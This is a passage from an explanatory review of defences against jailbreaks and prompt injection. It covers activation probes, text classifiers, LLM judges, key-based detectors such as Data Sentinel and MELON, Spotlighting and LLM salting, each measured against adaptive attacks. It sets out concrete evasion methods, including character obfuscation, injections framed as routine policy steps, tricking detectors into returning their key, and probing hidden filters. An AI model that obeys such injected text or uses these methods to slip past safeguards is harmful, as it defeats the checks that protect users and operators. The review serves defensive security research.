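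Training on more examples of alarming but harmless prompts did not solve the problem either. HSF's false positive rate on these prompts fell only to 27%, and the share of ordinary GCG attacks it caught fell from 38% to 23%. SaP's false positive rate fell to 1%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 73% to 41%.

Probes make such errors partly because they learn superficial features of their training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) attributes much of their apparent accuracy to trigger words and the way people phrase instructions. In one comparison, probes correctly classified at least 99% of malicious prompts but only 18% to 37% of harmless rewrites of those prompts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) likewise found that probes for prompt injection rely partly on the position, length and formatting of the text. An attacker who knows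 which features a probe relies on can change them without changing the request.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), tracks a prompt through all the model's layers. They expected a harmless prompt to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout. A jailbreak, which is built around a harmful request, should resemble harmful prompts in some layers and move towards harmless ones as the model prepares to comply. MTK tests for this change in three steps.

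1. The operator collects 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and stores their activations at every layer.
2. For each new prompt and each layer, MTK sorts the 1,600 stored prompts by distance and notes where the harmless ones come in the order. If the five nearest are harmful and the sixth is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 6. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.
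3. This gives one number per layer. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts flags the sequence if it looks unusual.

Against ten existing jailbreaks that were not adapted to it, MTK had an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models. Against the adapted attack, it caught 76% of prompts on Llama2 and 85% on Vicuna, which limited the joint measure to 0.17 and 0.13. The joint measure is less certain for MTK than for the other detectors because MTK's true positive rate is neither very high nor very low. If success and evasion are not independent, the true joint rate on Llama2 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.24.

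MTK is harder to optimise against because it uses neighbour ranks, which change in jumps. A tiny change in the activations usually leaves the order of the neighbours the same, so it doesn't show the attacker which direction would help. The attacker has to optimise a smooth substitute instead, and the ranks may not change as intended. MTK also checks every layer, so a prompt that looks suspicious in only some layers is more likely to be noticed.

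However, making prompts that evade the detector harder to find does not remove them. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomised image detector also failed until they corrected its setup. Here, the same people designed both the defence and the attacks. They tried three substitutes with nine settings each on Llama2, and the highest joint measure was 0.19.

Some of these results suggest that the substitutes were poor. With one of them, raising the weight on evasion from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the share of attacks that MTK caught from 75% to 100%, and none of the attacks jailbroke the model any more. An attack that tries harder to evade a detector should not become easier to catch. Another substitute gives better evidence for MTK. At the highest evasion weight, MTK caught only 29% of the prompts, but only 21% of the prompts still jailbroke the model, so evasion did weaken the jailbreak.

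Zhang and colleagues concede that a stronger attack might keep a prompt's activations near harmless ones at every layer and still get a harmful answer. This concession is serious because Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, had already defeated both probes and detectors that learn a region of normal activations. MTK's code is public, but as of early December 2026, nobody else appears to have published an attack on it. Until independent researchers attack it, the figures of 0.17 and 0.13 measure only how well its designers' attacks worked.

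The models are also old, small and closely related. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and other researchers made Vicuna-7B by training Llama 2 further on conversations. Each model has about seven billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies now run.

The test of false alarms also favoured MTK, because a quarter of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, the same collection as the test prompts. MTK flagged only 2% of these alarming but harmless test prompts. A false positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts is far too high for a large service. At a rate of 0.1%, MTK caught 19% of ordinary GCG attacks, compared with 12% for HSF and 3% for HiddenDetect.

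Even with a joint measure of 0.17, a detector gives limited protection against an attacker with white-box access. The attacker can run the model and the detector privately, discard the prompts that fail and send only one that works, so the operator would never see the failures.

### Attackers who know the design but lack the weights

A company can rule out the attack that Zhang and colleagues used by keeping its model and probe on its own servers. An attacker may still know the design and learn by trial and error. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest, *LLMail-Inject*, under roughly these conditions. The 839 participants wrote emails containing prompt injections, which had to make an AI assistant send a message its user had not asked for. The organisers explained how each defence worked and gave feedback on every attempt, with no penalty for failure.

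One of the defences, TaskTracker, compares a model's activations before and after it reads the emails. A linear probe on the difference predicts whether the text has drawn the model away from its task. At one level, GPT-4o-mini was the assistant and the injection also had to steal a figure from another email. There, 44% of the teams that tried to beat TaskTracker succeeded. Across all levels in the main phase, teams that beat TaskTracker needed about 159 attempts on average before their first success. By both measures, TaskTracker did better than a text classifier and worse than a language model used as a judge.

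TaskTracker caught more attacks when it used the activations of newer models. After the contest, the organisers replayed 25,323 emails from the main phase that had triggered the assistant's email tool. TaskTracker caught 76% of them with Phi-3, 88% with Phi-4 and 95% with Phi-3.5 MoE. Participants couldn't test their emails against the newer versions when they wrote them, so the figures don't show how many would get through after a new round of attempts.

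A linear probe has only a few thousand weights and takes little computing to retrain, so an operator could replace it far more often than a whole model. This makes it look more like the easily changed key that Kerckhoffs wanted. But its weights are no more random than those of other classifiers, and a replacement trained on similar data would probably miss many of the same attacks.

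## Fine-tuned text classifiers and language models used as judges

A probe needs the activations of the model it protects, and companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't get them. They can instead check prompts with a separate filter that reads only the text. Most of these filters are either small language models trained to label prompts or larger ones given written instructions for judging them.

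### How the two kinds work

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a general language model. Its developer adds a final layer that produces a score, then trains the whole network further on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. If *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers that the network computes for a text *x*, the score is

*s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*))),

where training sets the weights *w* and *b*. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the usual threshold is 0.5. A linear probe can use the same formula, but training a probe leaves the network that computes *h* unchanged.

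Meta's Prompt Guard, the academic project PIGuard, and the detector from the security company Protect AI are all fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a public model from Microsoft. They have about 86 million to 184 million weights, so running them on every prompt takes little compute.

A judge is a language model that reads the prompt along with a description of what to look for, then writes a verdict. Meta trained Llama Guard to do this with a fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons about whether a message breaks a written policy that the operator supplies. OpenAI Guardrails, a software framework released in October 2025, uses an ordinary language model as the judge, by default GPT-4.1 mini. It blocks a prompt if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.7 that the prompt is a jailbreak.

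| Filter | Kind | What an attacker can get |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, Protect AI, PIGuard | Small classifier | The weights |
| Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Judge | The weights |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Judge | The judge's instructions, and paid access to the model that follows them |
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | Classifier | A verdict on each text sent to the service |
| Model Armor (Google) | Proprietary detector | Responses from the service |

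### Detection rates on fixed attacks

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested several of these filters on prompt injections that nobody had tuned to evade them. Protect AI's detector caught 86%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%, and a small version of Llama Guard caught 42%. Llama Guard's low figure is unsurprising, since it screens mainly for harmful content.

The same filters wrongly flagged 22%, 15% and 18% of a set of harmless prompts about subjects such as security and AI instructions. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often the filters would block ordinary traffic. Even a simple list of suspicious words and patterns, which caught only 3.5% of attacks, flagged 23% of the same harmless prompts.

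Shire and Kim also trained their own classifiers. The best had an F1 score of 0.99 on ordinary test data but blocked 31% of the difficult prompts from public collections. In one training run, about a third of all the difficult prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so raising the threshold slightly would not have helped.

Classifiers also tend to miss kinds of attack that were absent from their training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a classifier that caught every attack of two kinds included in its training data, but only 18% of 300 obfuscated prompts, a kind not included. Protect AI's detector caught all 300 obfuscated prompts and about 80% of the attacks of the other two kinds.

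Retraining can help a classifier catch a known kind of attack. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the PIGuard classifier at first caught 24% of injections meant to act immediately and 47% of those that wait for a trigger. After further training on similar examples, it caught about 94% of both. But the developer has to learn about a new kind of attack before training on it, and an adaptive attacker can keep looking for others.

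### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations, tested what happens when attackers keep searching for prompts that get past a filter. They released their results in October 2025 and published the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Three added instructions to the model's prompt, three trained the model to resist attacks, four were filters, and two were detectors that depend on a hidden test (Data Sentinel and MELON). They used four kinds of attacker, each of which proposed an attack, observed the result and tried to improve on it.

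| Attacker | How it improved its attacks | What information it had |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based program | Calculated which changes to the text would help | The model's internal calculations |
| Reinforcement learning | Trained a language model to write attacks that scored better | The target's replies, a score for each attempt, and the section of the defence's paper explaining its method |
| Search program | Had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising earlier attempts | The target's replies, a grade from another model and, for filters, the filter's score and verdict |
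| More than 500 people | Revised their own attempts in a contest with $20,000 in prizes | The agent's reasoning and actions, and whether the attack had worked |

Nasr and colleagues used only the search program and the human contestants to attack the filters. They ran the search program on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages, files and bookings. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

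The table gives results for three of the four models tested. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many user tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Llama 3.3 70B | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
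| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard had stopped the fixed attack every time, so a test using only that attack would have missed this weakness. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Protect AI's detector reduced that number just as much and stopped far fewer adapted attacks.

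Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the search did better against GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI's detector than with no filter, even though a filter cannot help an attack. Chance probably explains part of this, and Nasr and colleagues left out some scenarios when they tested that detector.

The filters made the search somewhat longer. In scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one. The extra queries matter little to an attacker who can test attacks freely on a copy of the system.

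Model Armor, the only proprietary filter of the four, did no better than Protect AI's detector when Gemini was the agent. On the other models it did better than Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard, but PIGuard, whose weights are public, beat it on all of them. The search program didn't use any filter's weights, so the comparison shows that an attacker who can see a filter's scores can get past the filter without them. It doesn't show how much Google gains by keeping Model Armor's weights secret.

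The human contestants did not know the organisers might be using defences, yet they produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. Both people and the search program attacked 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. The best person who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The contest doesn't measure how much a filter helps. On five of the six models tested with Prompt Guard, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it, probably because different people attempted the two versions or because they had different amounts of practice.

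### Injections that look like ordinary business text

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a routine step, such as one required by company policy, rather than telling the agent to disregard its user. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors cannot flag such text, especially out of context, without blocking legitimate text much more often.

Legitimate workplace emails and documents contain many similar requests. A filter that reads only the document has no information about who wrote it, whether the policy exists or what the user asked the agent to do. If an attacker and an honest colleague write the same sentence, the filter gives both the same score, whatever its weights are. Because attacks are rare, blocking even an uncommon phrase may stop more legitimate documents than injections, and attackers could then choose another phrase.

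Giving the filter more context helps only a little. DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's request as well as the document, and removes injections from the document instead of blocking it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it with the search program that Nasr and colleagues had built, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 83%. Some of the successful injections were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task.

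Filters can also miss attacks that were not designed to evade them. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes an automated attacker that searches for injections against web-browsing AI agents. In tests run afterward, Llama Guard 4 caught 14% of the injections the attacker had found, and the first version of Prompt Guard caught 22%.

### What public weights reveal

Anyone who can download a filter can compare it with the model its developer started from. In July 2024, Meta released the weights of the first Prompt Guard, which it had built from a multilingual version of DeBERTa. Within days, Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, compared the two models' weights and found that training had hardly changed those for single letters. This suggested that the filter had learned little about text broken up into separate letters. It missed nearly all attacks written with spaces between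 the letters, though large language models could still read them.

Priyanshu found the weakness with two public files and a simple calculation, without having to send the filter thousands of trial prompts. Meta could have hidden the weakness for longer by keeping Prompt Guard's weights private, but an attacker who tried common ways of disguising text would probably still have found it.

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tried such disguises on six filters. They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks using twelve methods that changed characters, for instance by replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, and eight that replaced or misspelled influential words. Four of the five researchers work at Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI.

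The table shows the share of prompt injections that each filter missed, averaged over the methods of each type. It omits the sixth filter, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, which was tested only on jailbreaks.

| Filter | Unaltered injections missed | Missed after character changes | Missed after word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
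| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Changing words barely affected Prompt Guard but defeated version 2 of Protect AI's detector most of the time, while changing characters had nearly the opposite effect. An attacker who knows which filter is in use can therefore choose the right method immediately. One way of hiding text in special characters fooled every filter every time.

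These figures measure only whether the altered text got past the filter. Hackett and colleagues ran some checks that the altered prompts still worked on a language model, but acknowledge that more rigorous tests are needed.

Hackett and colleagues also examined whether an open filter can help attackers defeat a closed one. The word-based methods rank words by how strongly they influence the filter's decision before changing any of them. If the filter gives a score, a program can easily do this by removing each word in turn and measuring how the score changes. Azure Prompt Shield gives only a verdict, which usually stays the same when one word is removed. They therefore ranked the words with version 2 of Protect AI's detector and used that ranking to attack Azure Prompt Shield.

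The borrowed ranking helped seven of the eight methods on prompt injections, and the average share of injections that got past Azure Prompt Shield rose from about 64% to 70%. On jailbreaks it helped six methods, but the largest improvement was only three prompts out of 78. Information from an open filter can therefore help attackers get past a closed one, but the benefit was modest, and Azure Prompt Shield was the only closed filter tested.

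HiddenLayer, another company that sells AI security, argues that many filters share weaknesses because their developers train them on similar public data. It reports finding short strings that make both classifiers and judges misclassify prompts, and says that strings found on a small version of one open judge also worked on a larger version. It gives mainly selected examples and no overall success rates, so its report doesn't show how common the problem is.

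Judges can also be vulnerable to prompt injections because they are language models. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, a HiddenLayer article, McCauley and Schulz (2025) report that text in a prompt could manipulate both the judge in OpenAI Guardrails and the model it was protecting. They knew the judge's instructions and default settings, which OpenAI had published. They demonstrated one jailbreak and one prompt injection but did not measure how often the method works.

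### Attacks designed by AI agents

Until recently, designing a new white-box attack required a specialist who knew the research literature. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. The agents received code for 33 published attack methods, the results of each, and a program for testing new ones. They repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it and used the result to plan the next. Each method was a program that searches for attacks, as GCG does.

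One target was the version of gpt-oss-safeguard with about 20 billion weights. Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack methods in two separate runs of 100 trials, using a single harmful request. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published method made the safeguard label 48% of these requests as safe, while the best methods from the two runs achieved 75% and 80%. These figures cover only the safeguard, so a model behind it might still have refused some of the requests.

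The agents relied heavily on published work. Most of their progress came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new ideas.

Another experiment tested how much the literature mattered by comparing agents given only the original GCG method with agents given the full collection. It used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a different task, making the model produce random strings. Progress was measured by a loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the string. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full collection and 2.12 without it. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with it and 6.03 without it. These figures may understate the value of the literature, because the agents still had internet access and Claude found another published method online.

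The experiment suggests that published attack research now helps people who can't apply it themselves, because an agent can read the code, adapt it and run the tests. It doesn't show how well the agents would have attacked gpt-oss-safeguard without access to that research.

The computing is also cheap. Each attack in the final test had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take five minutes at full speed and perhaps 15 to 30 minutes in practice. Renting the chip for that long costs roughly a dollar. Developing a method also means paying for the agent, but the attacker can reuse the method on any number of requests.

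An attacker who can download a filter therefore needs little expertise or money to become well informed. Filters available only as a service avoid this attack, because the search needs the target's weights. Many of the attack strings are probably gibberish like GCG's, so a perplexity filter might catch them, but the researchers did not test the two filters together.

### What these filters still stop

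Classifiers work well against attacks with obvious wording. Wang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on two versions of the same injections, with GPT-4o as the agent. The filter cut the attack success rate from 38.6% to 0.1% when the injections told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when they simply stated what the attacker wanted. The filter had learned to recognise a common phrase, so attackers could avoid detection by leaving it out.

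Large language models used as judges handle varied wording better. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injections, then removes them. Wang and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4.1 as the judge and found that it cut the success rate of the two strongest fixed attacks in AgentDojo from about 42% to 2.5% or less. However, 93% of the adaptive search program's attacks still succeeded, nearly as many as the 94% that succeeded against Prompt Guard.

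These filters are therefore most useful against people who copy known attacks or give up after a few attempts. Nasr and colleagues likewise see detectors as a useful but limited protection against unsophisticated attackers. Whether this protection is worthwhile depends partly on how much the filter disrupts ordinary work. Nasr and colleagues found that Prompt Guard reduced the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed by only two percentage points, but Wang and colleagues measured a ten-point drop with GPT-4o.

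## Detectors that depend on a hidden test or random secret

Classifiers and judges have no key of the kind Kerckhoffs wanted, so some researchers have tried to build defences that do. They publish the method but expect a small piece of information, such as a random string or the wording of a test, to stay secret. To do the work of a cipher key, this secret has to meet three requirements:

1. The attacker can't guess it, because a computer picks it at random from a very large number of possibilities.
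2. The operator can replace it at no cost.
3. The attack is impossible without it.

Two of the designs in this section, Data Sentinel and MELON, detect prompt injections. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that a model is less likely to follow instructions in it, and LLM salting changes the model itself.

### A phrase the model must repeat

Data Sentinel is a form of known-answer detection, which checks a document by seeing whether it distracts a language model from a simple task.

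1. The detector generates a random string, which serves as the key. In published tests it is seven letters long.
2. It tells a separate language model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted document.
3. If the model's answer contains the key, the document passes. If not, the detector assumes that the model obeyed an instruction in the document, and flags it.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this the most effective of the detectors it compared, although it missed injections that failed to override the instruction to repeat the key. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be more easily diverted from that instruction. They alternated between running a search program to find text that both got past the detector and hijacked the protected model, and training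 the detection model to fail the test on documents containing that text. They also trained it to keep repeating the key when a document was clean. The training took about three hours on one graphics chip and cost $0.90.

Data Sentinel flagged almost no clean documents and missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks. Liu and colleagues also tested three attacks designed to evade it, assuming, as is standard in cryptography, that the attacker knew everything except the key. The detector missed at most 6% of these injections, except when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's. It missed 87% when both tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

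*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need to know the key. The detection model reads the key and the document in the same prompt, so text in the document can get the model to repeat the key. The same text can still hijack the protected model, which never receives the test. The researchers wrote their attack by hand, without access to any model weights. Across 500 random keys, the detection model followed the injected text and returned the key 94.8% of the time.

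They then tried the attack with seven kinds of injected task. Data Sentinel caught 54% of the injections for summarisation, the kind of task used to train it, and between 1% and 13% for each of the other six. At best, the attack both passed the detector and completed the attacker's task about 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues had tried an attack that used much the same idea in different words. The detector had caught nearly all of those injections, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

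Choudhary and colleagues explain the weakness with two probabilities. Let *ε*₁ be the chance that the detection model obeys the test despite the injection, and *ε*₂ the chance that it obeys the injection. An ordinary injection gets through only in the first case. One written to return the key gets through in both:

miss rate = *ε*₁ + *ε*₂.

Making the model easier to distract lowers *ε*₁ but raises *ε*₂. If the model always obeyed one instruction or the other, *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ would add up to 1 and the detector would miss every such attack.

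The model missed 5% to 12% of the new attacks before this training and 47% to 99% after it. Choudhary and colleagues take this as evidence that the training made the detector worse. However, in their tests the untrained model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean documents, so it caught the attacks mainly by flagging nearly everything. Liu and colleagues measured false positive rates of at most 10% for known-answer detection without the training, so the two set-ups must have differed.

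Choudhary and colleagues argue that hiding the wording of the test would not solve the problem, because an attacker can still exploit the difference between any such test and the user's real task. Training on the new attacks would mean teaching the model to obey injections in general but disobey those that ask for the key, and attackers can phrase such requests in countless ways. They recommend a detector that doesn't have to obey injections at all, which would make it an ordinary classifier with no key.

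Nasr and colleagues defeated Data Sentinel differently, by using reinforcement learning to write text that made a model classify spam when its user had asked for sentiment analysis, or the reverse. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the text got past the detector every time. In their published example, the text presented the attacker's task as the main one and the user's as a step towards it.

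### A second run with a different task

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a defense for AI agents based on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the injected text and little on the user's request. It tests for this by running the agent's model twice.

1. In the normal run, the agent reads the user's request and any documents it has fetched, and proposes its next tool calls, which are actions such as sending an email or making a payment.
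2. In the second run, the same model reads the same documents but has a neutral task, such as summarising them, in place of the user's request.
3. MELON stores any tool calls from the second run. It keeps them for later comparison, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's.
4. It compares each call proposed in the normal run with the stored ones. If two are very similar, the documents probably caused the action, and MELON stops the agent before it acts.

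Against four fixed attacks from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16% to 0.24% with GPT-4o and from 28.5% to 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B. It roughly doubled the number of model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 80% to 68%. Some of the failed tasks were requests, such as paying a bill, in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. MELON also checks only tool calls, but in 73% of the successful attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, the attacker aimed to influence what the agent told the user, for example by getting it to recommend an expensive purchase.

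The secret in MELON is the neutral task, but its wording is fixed and Zhu and colleagues published it. Nasr and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing it, using Llama 3.3 70B and their automated search program. Without information about MELON, the program succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that triggered the harmful action only in the normal run. Given the paper and the code, it quickly found injections that detected the second run and stayed inactive during it, and its success rate rose to 95%.

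These two figures are a rare direct measurement of how much secrecy helps a defense. Knowing the design reduced the attacker's failures from 24% to 5% of attempts, so about four-fifths of the protection that MELON still gave depended on the attacker not knowing its design. But MELON gave little protection even when its design was secret. An attacker with many possible targets would need to attack about 1.3 of them per success without knowing the design and 1.05 when knowing it. Secrecy might help more against an attacker who can't first test injections on a protected agent.

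An operator could instead pick the neutral task at random for each run. Zhu and colleagues tried summarising, grammar checking, translation and sentiment analysis, and the success rate of a fixed attack stayed between about 1% and 1.4%. Random choice would make it harder to write an injection that detects the second run. It probably wouldn't stop the attacks that succeeded 76% of the time, since the search program found those without using any information about the second run.

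Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses *n* neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. If *μ* is the expected score for an attack and *θ* is the threshold for flagging one, then

probability of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2*n*(*μ* − *θ*)²).

With 100 tasks, *μ* = 0.7 and *θ* = 0.5, the bound is about 0.0003. It holds only if the scores are independent and *μ* is above *θ*, and an adaptive attacker tries to push *μ* below *θ*. Using 100 tasks would also require 100 extra runs of the model at every step.

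### Random markers around untrusted text

Spotlighting, developed at Microsoft, tries to show a model which parts of its prompt are untrusted. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the system prompt explains how the software has marked the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey any instructions in it.

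- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that every part of the document carries a mark.
- Encoding converts the whole document into a code that the model can read, such as base64.

Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 documents containing injected instructions to answer with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting halved the attack success rate, and datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% when the task was to summarise the document. Encoding cut it to 0%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo then made more mistakes on ordinary tasks. GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

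They also considered an attacker who had the entire system prompt and could copy a fixed delimiter to make part of the document look like trusted text. Because of this risk, they advised against using delimiting at all. For datamarking, they suggested generating a new random marker each time the software calls the model. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*ᵏ. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possible markers, and a stolen marker is useless because the software is very unlikely to use it again.

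A random marker prevents forgery, but an injection can work without forging the marker. The model still has to read the marked text to do its job, and the text may lead it to treat some extra action as part of that job. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting only about 1% of the time, while their search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human contestants produced another 265 successful attacks. These results may not apply fully to random markers, because Nasr and colleagues describe the defence as using special delimiter tokens, which sounds closest to the version Hines and colleagues advised against.

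Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives more relevant evidence, because it tested a version of Spotlighting with markers spread throughout the untrusted text. The testers prepared their injections against an undefended Gemini 2.0, so the injections could not have contained forged markers. Spotlighting was still only marginally successful at stopping them, and keeping the marker secret could not have helped.

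### Changing each copy of the model

Many companies run copies of the same few public models, so a jailbreak developed on one copy may work on all of them. *Locking it down* (Vörös) describes LLM salting, a defence against this from the security company Sophos. The name comes from password security. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and attackers used to prepare huge tables of scrambled common passwords that they could use against any site. A salt is a random string that the website adds to each password before scrambling it, so that a table prepared in advance no longer matches.

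LLM salting changes how a model represents refusal internally. Vörös first took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. According to earlier research by Arditi and colleagues, this difference gives a direction in activation space that controls whether the model refuses. Vörös then trained the model further on a mixture of ordinary and harmful requests, rewarding it for continuing to refuse the harmful ones but penalising activations that pointed in the old direction.

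Vörös tested this on two models, using 300 GCG jailbreaks for each that had all worked on the original version. After salting, the success rate fell to 2.75% on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. On LLaMA-2-7B, 40% to 60% of the jailbreaks still worked after ordinary further training or with a different system prompt.

Salting therefore blocks most jailbreaks prepared on the original model. Vörös did not report tests in which an attacker ran a new search against the salted copy, and left larger models and other types of jailbreak to future work. The tests also don't show whether a jailbreak prepared on one salted copy would work on another, which matters because an attacker who knows the method can make their own salted copy. Every copy starts with the same refusal direction and is trained to avoid it, and Vörös suggests that salting effectively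 reverses that direction. If so, separately salted copies may resemble one another.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) describes a newer method meant to stop people who download a model from finding its refusal direction and editing the weights to remove it. The method replaces the activations that trigger refusals with random substitutes and adjusts other weights so that the model still refuses. This may make the direction harder to find, but the substitutes can't be kept secret from the attacker, who has the weights that produce them.

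### Why most of these secrets are not keys

The table compares the four designs with the three requirements for a key.

| Design | Can the attacker guess the secret? | Is it free to replace? | Is the attack impossible without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Sentinel | No. Seven random letters give about 8 billion keys, and each document allows only one or a few guesses | Yes, the detector can use a new key for every document | No, the injected text can make the model return the key |
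| MELON | No guess is needed for the published version. A random choice among a few tasks would be easy to guess | Yes, changing the task takes no training | No, 76% of attacks succeeded without it |
| Spotlighting with random markers | No, if the marker is long enough | Yes, the software can use a new one for every call | No, the injection can work from inside the marked text |
| LLM salting | Unclear, because every copy learns to avoid the same direction | No, each change requires more training | Mostly, for reused GCG jailbreaks. Nobody appears to have tested a new search against a salted copy |

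Data Sentinel and Spotlighting with random markers meet the first two requirements about as well as a cipher does. They fail the third because the secret only stops an attacker from guessing the key or forging a marker, and the attacker can get the model to carry out an instruction without doing either. With a cipher, the enemy has to recover the key or find a flaw in the method, since nothing written in an intercepted message can make the cipher machine reveal its key.

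LLM salting works more like password salting than like a secret key. Websites usually store the salt beside the scrambled password, so a thief gets both, but the salt still forces the thief to start again for each password. Salting a model could likewise make it harder to attack many companies at once, but it would not protect any one of them from an attacker willing to run a new search.

Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to one in early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Hobbyists imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Language models read their instructions, the untrusted document and any secret test as a single stream of text, and Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to give current models a separate channel for instructions.

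## What an attacker can learn by querying a hidden filter

Most companies hide the filter itself rather than rely on a random secret. They run it on their own servers and don't publish its weights. But anyone with an account can send prompts and see which ones get through. How much this secrecy helps depends on what each response reveals and how many prompts an attacker can send before the company reacts.

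### What a response gives away

| What the attacker sees | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| A score | Whether a change to the prompt helped, even if the filter still blocked it |
| Only a block or a pass | Which side of the threshold the prompt falls on |
| The layer that blocked the prompt | Which safeguard to work on next |
| A stated reason | Which rule the prompt broke, and so what to reword |
| The delay before a refusal | Roughly how far the prompt got, since an input filter can refuse before the model writes anything |

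A filter's verdict, block or pass, gives an attacker at most one bit of information, and less if the attacker could have predicted it. If a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 variants of a prompt, each verdict gives about 0.01 bits on average. The attacker almost always sees a block and can't tell which blocked variant came closest to passing.

Many such answers together can still reveal which filter a system uses. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified which of four open-source filters an AI agent was using just by sending it prompts, and in several set-ups they were right every time. An attacker who identifies an open filter can download it and gain white-box access, so hiding its name protects it only briefly.

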